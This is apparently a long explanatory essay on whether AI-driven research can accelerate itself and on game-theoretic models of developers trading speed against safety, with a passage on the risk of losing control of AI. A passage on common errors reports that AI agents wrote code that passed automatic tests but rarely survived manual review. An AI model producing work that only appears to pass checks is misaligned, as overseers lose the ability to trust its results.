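In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible for AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

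Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks, all of which are necessary. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on them per unit of computing power. Both rise as the technology advances. The developer has a fixed number of people and a fixed amount of computing power, and assigns them to tasks to get the most research done.

A hypothetical laboratory has 100 human researchers, AI that can do 90 percent of the research tasks, and enough computing power for the AI to do the work of 5,000 researchers. If the tasks can replace each other only to a limited extent (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), the laboratory produces as much research as about 3,800 people would without AI. If the AI's efficiency grew without limit while it could still do only 90 percent of the tasks, output would level off at the equivalent of 10,000 people, because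 the 100 humans would still have to do the remaining tenth. If the AI instead learned to do every task but became no more efficient, output would stop at the equivalent of 5,100 people, because the same computing power would have to cover more tasks.

An acceleration that lasts therefore requires two conditions:

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

When the technology level rises by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ percent. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ. As before, λ accounts for crowding and β for ideas getting harder to find. A surplus on one condition cannot make up for a shortfall on the other, so combining them into a single total can hide the shortfall. Tadepalli's rough estimates suggest that efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

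In this model, growth can explode even though AI never takes over all of the research, because the human share can shrink towards zero without reaching it. Whether growth explodes depends on the speed of automation, which outsiders can partly observe. But the model includes only the computing power that runs automated researchers. Shortages of computing power for experiments or training could stop an acceleration that satisfies both conditions.

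### The time each cycle takes

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, all growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a consequence of the formula and does not hold in general. His counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A

With natural logarithms, the solution is *A* = *A*₀^(e^t), where *A*₀ is the starting level. Starting from 2, *A* is about 6.6 at time 1, 168 at time 2 and 1.1 million at time 3. The percentage growth rate keeps rising. But *A* always takes the same time to square, 0.69 units, so it is finite at every date. The equation could apply if *A* is the number of automated researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from each other.

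A rising growth rate does not prove that growth is hyperbolic. If an AI measure grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, and its growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, it would still never reach infinity.

A log A is only a narrow exception among equations of this kind, which treat feedback as instantaneous. Real developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one such cycle the generation time. If every generation takes a year, only finitely many fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite, however large the improvements become.

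Reaching infinity at a finite date requires infinitely many generations before that date, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough that the total time is finite. Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which automated researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4, the model reaches infinity after four years. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so *A* never becomes infinite in finite time. If the sum is finite, the size of the improvements hardly matters, and adding one unit per generation is enough.

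Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent may be able to rewrite the software around it in seconds, but better training methods take months and a new way of making chips can take decades. Growth could still be very fast with a minimum generation time. If no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month, the first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, nearly four years in all. The technology then doubles every month, growing exponentially by a factor of about 4,000 a year. Ord considers a path like this plausible, in which growth starts at human speed, accelerates for a period, becomes exponential at a much faster rate, and finally plateaus. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

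Richardson's version based on the gap between two arsenals ruled out a runaway race before he looked at any data, whereas the power law kA^r is biased towards one. A modeller who cares about the most extreme outcomes should at least try a version with a delay. Measuring *r* over a limited period cannot show whether growth would reach infinity, because that depends on how the feedback behaves at levels nobody has observed.

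How fast *A* appears to grow also depends on what it measures. Computers' chess ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, but a rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so strength has grown exponentially. Some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. A system that fails on 1 percent of its tasks completes about 100 tasks per failure, and one that fails on 0.1 percent completes about 1,000. For a system that never fails, the number is infinite. Ord warns that the "time horizon" used by the AI evaluator METR, the length of task that a model can complete half of the time, behaves somewhat like this. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on one kind of task but might still lack other abilities.

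### The forecast for 13 November 2026

World population provides a long record of growth that looked hyperbolic. In 1960 the Austrian scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues collected 24 estimates of it, from the time of Christ to 1958. Population models usually assumed that crowding slows growth. Von Foerster argued that people can communicate and work together against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. The formula that fitted best was

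N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where *N* is the population and *t* is the year. This corresponds to an *r* of about 2 in the equation dN/dt = kN^r, so the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the population. The typical deviation from the data was only 7 percent. The formula reaches infinity on 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. According to Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.

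When the day came, the population was about 8.3 billion. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) estimates it at 8,300,678,395 on 1 July 2026, based on United Nations projections, with growth of 0.83 percent a year.

The formula performed well for decades after its publication. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists his 1987 note in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

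By then the process behind the formula had changed. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, date the switch to slower growth to around 1970. Yakovenko, who plots 1/*N* against time so that hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line, puts the departure from the hyperbolic curve after 2000. The two dates are compatible because the size of a population reflects decades of earlier growth, so it falls behind the formula later than the growth rate does. At the start of the 2000s the formula implied growth of 3.7 percent a year, while the actual rate was roughly 1.2 percent, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. For the middle of 2023 the formula gives 54 billion people, but the actual population was 8.06 billion.

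The immediate cause of the break was that people had fewer children. Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* gives about 5.3 births per woman in 1963, 3.3 in 1990 and 2.2 in 2026. Zaccone and Trachenko mention rising education as a possible cause. Alexander's *1960* (2019) describes the earlier growth as a loop in which more people produced more technology, which supported more people. Technology kept advancing after the 1960s but no longer sped up population growth. Under Cunningham and colleagues' rule, one elasticity on the loop fell to zero or below, so the strength of the other links no longer mattered.

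Ord's point about generation time explains why the formula had to fail before its date. Under the formula, each doubling takes about half of the time left before that date, so in early 2022 the population would have had to double in two and a half years, which no birth rate could achieve.

Yakovenko also disputes the formula's account of the past. With modern data, he finds hyperbolic growth only from about 1700 to 2000. Around 1700 the speed of growth roughly quadrupled, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If he is right, the formula fit two thousand years of data closely even though the process changed during that time. The margin of five and a half years did not account for another such change, because it measured only how precisely the data fixed the date if the formula continued to hold.

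Newer forecasts disagree on when the world's population will peak. Yakovenko's formula puts the peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. The UN-based estimate for 2026 is already above that, although he fitted his formula to World Bank figures, which run slightly lower. The United Nations expects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, describes a paper by two economists that puts the peak at 2056.

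Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population either, as TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported when the forecast came out. Rocha (2026), who discussed the work with von Foerster, calls it tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*. According to Rocha, von Foerster wanted people to act on population growth before finite resources forced them to, and thought that past data are a poor guide to systems that adapt and regulate themselves.

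Alexander suggests that AI might restore the broken loop, because it could turn money into researchers without waiting for people to be born and grow up. The generation time would then be how long it takes to pay for chips and train a new model. Ord proposes that governments require the leading AI companies to report how long their training cycles take.

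## Estimating how strong the feedback in AI research is

The loops in AI research sustain an acceleration if their strengths add up to more than 1, but nobody can observe that sum directly. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three elasticities that researchers could measure, at least in principle:

return to research × gain in research effort from better models × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

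The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when training needs less computing power to reach a given capability. Research effort includes staff, the chips that run experiments, and the AI systems that do research work. Combining these into one quantity is a strong assumption, but it lets a modeller use the record of human research to predict what AI research will achieve.

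### The return to research

In Jones's equation, a technology that improves at a steady rate grows λ/β times as fast as its research workforce. That ratio is the return to research, so a modeller can calculate the return from the two growth rates without knowing λ and β separately. In the earlier example, the technology grows 6 percent a year and the workforce 4 percent, so the return is 1.5. This works because, at a steady rate of progress, the effect of growing research effort cancels the effect of new ideas getting harder to find. If progress is already speeding up, the ratio of the growth rates understates the return.

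For AI, Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year, which means efficiency triples. To measure the growth of research effort, they would ideally weight the growth of each input by its share of spending, because a company that spends well buys each input until an extra dollar on any of them brings the same progress. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. They do not know the spending shares, so they assume that total effort tripled. Growth this fast has to be measured in logarithms, so the return, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort, is ln 3/ln 3, or 1.

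The estimated gain in capability from better algorithms is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining the results of many benchmarks into one scale. Across models, the index rises about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, or 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as doubling the number of chips.

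The condition then becomes 1 × (gain in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1, so one more index point has to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. For scale, Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart.

The tripling covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training on general data. Cunningham and colleagues also list two estimates for the whole training process, 3.5 times a year and 10 times a year. Putting these into the same formula moves the threshold a long way:

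| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

Their own estimate of the actual gain is about 9 percent per point. The loop is therefore too weak to sustain an acceleration if either of the first two figures is right, but strong enough if the last one is.

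A modeller who uses the tenfold figure should also update the growth of research effort, because both rates have to describe the same period. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now also growing tenfold a year, the return goes back to 1 and the threshold to 15 percent.

### The 9 percent estimate

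The 9 percent figure combines a productivity estimate with the score difference between two Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 together with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey between the two releases, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point. Multiplying this 9 percent gain by 6.5 gives a loop strength of roughly 0.6.

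Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop weaker still. The staff were also rating a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Research effort also rises by less than staff productivity, because it includes chips too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training a model. If staff make up a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises the total by only 59 percent, or 3 percent per point.

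They also suggest estimating the number without asking staff. A better model is worth some number of extra copies of the old one, and older studies imply that one index point is worth about 15 to 30 percent more copies. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems, which nobody outside the companies knows, gives the gain in research effort. Even at 30 percent, the share would have to be about half for one point to raise research effort by 15 percent.

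| Quantity | Public evidence | What the companies could add |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Estimates of 3 to 10 times a year, uncertain for models since 2024 | The computing power used to train recent models |
| Growth of research effort | Staff numbers and chip supply | Spending on researchers, experiments and running AI, year by year |
| Gain in research effort from better models | Staff surveys and counts of code | Controlled trials, and the share of advances that AI produces |
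| Gain in capability from better algorithms | The link between training compute and index scores | Efficiency gains measured at several scales of training |

### What Anthropic has published

The fullest public account from inside a company is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the Anthropic Institute in June 2026. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company adopted in May 2026, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality. The fourfold estimate, also from this report, is the median answer of 130 research staff in March 2026. Favaro and Clark expect that the true gain was somewhat lower.

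Their evidence on research judgement is more interesting, because judgement seems the task most likely to stay human. They took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked it for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the two choices. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51 percent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. This shows that the models improved, but not that Claude has better judgement than the staff, because they picked moments when the human had chosen badly.

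In another experiment, agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, which is a problem in AI safety. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

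### METR's measurement of the speed-up

The most important estimate since September is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR looked at how fast Anthropic's models were improving, so it didn't have to estimate research output from staff opinions. It spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

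METR concluded that Anthropic improved its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the index score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards. The later pace is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

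*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

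METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

A doubled pace does not yet satisfy the loop condition, which requires that progress would keep speeding up even if staff and chips stopped growing. Anthropic's staff and chips grew throughout. METR's result does show that the feedback has become large enough to see in a company's output, which was doubtful a year earlier.

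The redactions matter because small differences in these numbers change how people read them. In the public version of its August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

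### What full automation would do

Other estimates cover what would happen once AI did all the research. Progress would then accelerate if the return to research, λ/β, were above 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimated that without the feedback loop through AI labour, past discoveries do not help later ones enough to sustain an acceleration.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses central estimates of the return from three fields of AI research, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging the underlying values gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

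Those returns are very uncertain. The 90 percent intervals for two of the three fields extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38, and a return below 1 would mean that progress fades. The estimate of λ, 1.40, also looks suspiciously high. Crowding should keep λ at or below 1, and a value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. One possible reason is that computing power grew at the same time as the workforce, so progress that came from chips was attributed to researchers. Chan and colleagues accept that this would bias the return upwards. They also mention errors that could bias it downwards, such as leaving out improvements made after pretraining.

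### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

Suppose a useful experiment takes 1 percent of the computing power of the largest training run. The computing power for one such run is then enough for 100 experiments, however many automated researchers a company has to design them. More efficient algorithms do not raise that number, because developers use the efficiency to train a larger model and the experiments have to grow with it. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow with the largest runs.

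It is unknown whether AI research needs large experiments. Small experiments may reveal little about large models, but researchers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to use changes in prices to estimate how easily companies can replace computing power with labour, but their results were inconclusive. To measure this, Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

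There is also evidence that algorithmic progress depends on scale. One study finds pretraining gains of 2.5 times a year for the largest models and only 1.5 times for small ones. If some improvements help only on ever larger machines, progress would slow once the supply of chips stopped growing. But researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large machines because they expected to have such machines, and with a fixed supply of chips they might look for different algorithms.

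Two tests of AI agents gave different results. Favaro and Clark report that Claude made the code for training a small model run about 52 times faster in April 2026, compared with about 3 times a year earlier. METR gave agents a similar job on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers had already put a lot of effort into speeding up. The agents found some cheap improvements, but few more after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each further 1 percent improvement, but its returns fell much more slowly. The results may differ only because the starting code in the first test left more room for improvement, and a laboratory's own code is probably more like NanoGPT's. However, Lorica reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

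### The November 2026 forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts five days after METR's assessment appeared. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was making progress at Anthropic happen 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. A rise from 1 to 1.7 is roughly 80 percent of a rise from 1 to 1.9. They stress that speeding up all progress by a factor of 1.7 is much harder than making each employee 1.7 times as productive.

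The forecasters now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if companies do not deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given this outcome a probability below 4 percent. The term means, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and lose its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

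Lifland and colleagues use several methods, most of which give a date in 2027. Extending the recent improvement in research judgement as a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that runs without close supervision gives late 2027. That share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August, according to Chan and colleagues. Extending the staff's own estimates of their productivity gives mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues also ran their full model and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, which gives a median of February 2027. Also requiring the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moves the date later, because the growth since then has to be slower.

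The agreement between these routes is weaker evidence than it seems, since nearly all of them start from data about one company. The February date also depends on METR's 80 percent figure, which METR calls a guess. When a model gives an observation a 4 percent chance, either the model or the observation may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for problems with the model and reached no strong conclusion. I expect METR's next measurement to move their dates at least as much as any change to the equations.

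### Common errors

Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work may not match their output. In an early-2025 trial by METR (2025), developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it was making them faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the 19 percent figure is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is a reason to distrust surveys. METR (2026) raised this concern when reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, and also questioned the sample size and framing of the report's survey.

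Even an accurate report of how much faster coding has become is a poor measure of how much faster research has become. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the same project takes 56 percent as long, so the research is only 1.8 times as fast. Some of the work would also never have been done without AI. Favaro and Clark describe 800 software fixes that would have taken a human four years, but counting all four years as time saved assumes that someone would otherwise have made every fix.

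**Benchmark gains may not reflect general capability.** Most tests in Anthropic's index have a clear goal and a result that a program can check. When METR ran an agent on some tasks from its 2025 trial, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed manual review. The index may also become less reliable as models improve, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

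**Assuming constant elasticities.** The 9 percent is an average over 16 index points. If productivity rose from 1 to 1.5 over the first ten points and from 1.5 to 4 over the last six, each early point would have added 4 percent and each recent one 18 percent, which is above the threshold of 15. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The gain could fall again if AI runs out of tasks it can take over.

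**Mistaking a change in the mix for acceleration.** The combined revenue of AI companies can grow faster each year even if no company speeds up, because the fastest-growing company makes up more of the total. This matters for estimating the feedback loop through revenue. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in part of 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company starts with 90 percent of revenue and triples it every year, while the other starts with 10 percent and grows tenfold every year, the total grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third.

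## Modelling the choice between speed and safety

Even if AI research can speed itself up, companies still decide how much to put into speed and how much into safety. In the simplest models of this decision, every developer chooses once, without seeing what the others choose. These one-shot models come from the economics of patent races, which newer work on AI companies, such as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), still builds on.

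### Patent races

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled identical firms competing for one invention. Each firm pays a sum at the start that determines its chance of finishing in any given year. The first to finish takes the whole prize. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* notes that this is not strictly a race, because past research does not improve a firm's chances and so no firm can pull ahead.

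Suppose the prize is worth $100 million, firms discount future money at 10 percent a year, and every $4 million spent at the start adds 0.1 to a firm's yearly rate of success. A firm with no rivals would spend $16 million and finish after two and a half years on average, with an expected profit of $64 million. Two rivals would spend about $25 million each, and the first would finish after about ten months on average, but their joint expected profit would be only $43 million. Each firm counts what it gains by finishing first and ignores its rival's loss of the same prize, so together they spend more on speed than would maximise their joint profit, though customers may still benefit from having the invention early.

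With a third rival, each firm spends a little less, about $21.5 million, because it is less likely to get the money back. Total spending still rises, and the invention arrives sooner. Loury found that this pattern holds generally.

Lee and Wilde (1980) reformulated Loury's model so that firms pay a running cost until one of them wins, instead of paying up front. In their version, each firm spends more when it has more rivals. A firm that doesn't win today may still win later, but that chance is worth little when there are many rivals, so winning today matters more. AI companies have both kinds of cost, since they commit money to data centres years ahead and pay their staff as they go.

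Changing the timing of payments can therefore reverse the effect of competition on each firm's effort. Gilbert (2006) surveyed research on competition and innovation in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* and found no prediction that holds across all market and technological conditions. He concluded that economists have many models with clear predictions and need to know which one suits the case at hand. Models that include a disaster also make clear predictions, and the choice among them likewise depends on the case.

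### Adding a shared disaster

In a patent race, the worst result of moving too fast is wasted money, and a firm that dislikes the odds can stay out and lose nothing. If the technology can cause a disaster for everybody, staying out does not protect the firm, because a rival may cause the disaster anyway.

In an illustrative game, two developers compete for a prize of 100, and the loser gets nothing. Each chooses to be either fast or safe. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a fast developer beats a safe one 80 percent of the time. If a fast developer wins, a disaster follows with probability *p* and leaves both with nothing. A safe winner never causes a disaster.

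A developer facing a safe rival expects a payoff of 50 if it is also safe and 80(1 − *p*) if it goes fast. Going fast is better when 80(1 − *p*) > 50, which means *p* < 0.375. A developer facing a fast rival expects 20 if it is safe and 50(1 − *p*) if it goes fast, so going fast is better when *p* < 0.6.

| Chance of disaster *p* | Against a safe rival: safe | Against a safe rival: fast | Against a fast rival: safe | Against a fast rival: fast |
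|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 64 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 24 | 20 | 15 |

Below 0.375, going fast is the best choice whatever the rival does, so both developers go fast, although they would both earn more if both stayed safe. Between 0.375 and 0.6, the best choice is to do what the rival does, so both going fast and both staying safe are Nash equilibria. Above 0.6, staying safe is the best choice whatever the rival does.

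Going fast raises a developer's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, whether its rival is safe or fast. But it puts at risk a prize worth 80 if the rival is safe and only 50 if the rival is fast, so a developer tolerates more danger when its rival is already going fast.

So far a disaster does not harm the loser, because it had lost anyway. If a disaster also does damage of 100 to each developer, the two thresholds fall to about 0.19 and 0.43. This damage also creates a hazard externality. At *p* = 0.15, a developer that goes fast against a safe rival exposes that rival to an expected loss of 12 (0.8 × 0.15 × 100), but going fast still yields the developer 56 instead of 50.

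### When a race is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither defected. The two-developer game fits this description only when *p* is below 0.375. Between 0.375 and 0.6 it is a stag hunt, a coordination game named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together but each can catch only a rabbit alone. Neither hunter gains by abandoning the stag as long as the other stays. In a stag hunt, a safety agreement would therefore need to assure each developer that the other is keeping to it, while in a prisoner's dilemma it would also need a penalty for breaking it.

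Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, find a similar division. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries choose between a baseline path to AGI and an accelerated one. The first to arrive gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. A baseline country beats an accelerating one with probability *x*, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

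(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a coordination game if the inequality runs the other way. With *A* = 100, *B* = 0 and *x* = 0.2, the left side is 30, so a cost of 20 gives a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 40 does not. The report's title is therefore stronger than its result.

In the RAND model, both countries accelerating is an equilibrium however large *c* is, because a country whose rival accelerates bears *c* whatever it does and may as well improve its odds. In the two-developer game, by contrast, a safe developer that wins prevents the disaster, so restraint is worthwhile even against a fast rival once *p* exceeds 0.6. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their result could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. With the numbers above, restraint would become the best response to an accelerating rival if the second country's acceleration added more than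 30 to *c*.

A 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, objects to the common argument that the United States and China cannot stop because each would race whatever the other did. Its two sides choose whether to build superintelligence at all. If neither builds, both get zero. Winning is worth *W*, losing costs the same amount, and with probability *q* the winner loses control of its AI, which costs both sides *D*. Breaking a pause that the rival keeps is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, so it pays only if

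*q* < *W*/(*W* + *D*).

The threshold is 50 percent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both publicly put the danger at 10 percent or more.

How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect this threshold, because a side that breaks a pause alone has nobody to lose to. The essay uses this point against writers who stress the horror of coming second. But fear of losing does raise the amount of trust that a pause requires. With *W* = 1, *D* = 9 and *q* = 0.2, a side prefers to pause if it is at least 44 percent sure that the other will. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, it has to be at least 71 percent sure.

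The essay's conclusion depends on the ratio of *D* to *W* as a few leaders see it, and nobody has measured that ratio. One reader commented that a leader who hopes superintelligence will save them from dying of old age may value winning very highly. If the benefit of winning is greater than the harm of losing, both sides may prefer a race to a pause when *q* is low enough. Game theorists call this a deadlock, and the players face no dilemma because they are getting what they want.

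Developers may also disagree about the danger. Suppose one of the two developers in the earlier game puts *p* at 0.2 and the other at 0.5. The optimist goes fast whatever the pessimist does. The pessimist would have kept an agreement to be safe, but with the optimist going fast, it expects 25 from going fast and 20 from staying safe. It therefore goes fast too, even though it regards the race as a mistake.

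Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on how a developer's gain from speed compares with the harm it expects that speed to do to itself. The gain is the improvement in its odds of winning multiplied by the difference in value between winning and losing. If the gain exceeds the harm, even when the rival holds back, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise, the developers either need to trust each other or need no agreement at all.

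In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the prisoner's dilemma for another reason: racing makes opponents more likely to race, an effect that a one-shot game cannot include.

### Hostility and information

In practice, developers can choose any level of safety and do not know exactly how capable their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

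A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that teams differ widely in ability, so a team gains little by cutting safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that in this model a disaster affects all teams equally, so no team can shift the harm onto others.

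The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. The added danger matters to the team only if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*. The gain ε*se*/μ equals the loss ε/*n* when

*s* = μ/(*en*),

or *s* = 1 if this comes to more than 1. More hostility and more teams both lower safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

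If teams know only their own capability, strong teams can afford to be safe and weak ones take risks. If everybody's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. A lead of *e* or more allows full safety, and half of that lead allows a safety of 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster when *e* = 0.5:

| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
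|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Ignorance is always safest, but it isn't a practical policy because developers can hardly avoid learning how capable they are. The order of the other two rows changes with μ. When capability matters a great deal, private knowledge leads to disaster only if the winner is weak, which requires every team to be weak, whereas public knowledge leads to disaster whenever the top two teams are close, which is much more likely.

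Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, question the assumption that the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, so in their model of two states a lead only improves the odds. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the states' capabilities minus their safety, the first state wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁)/(e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

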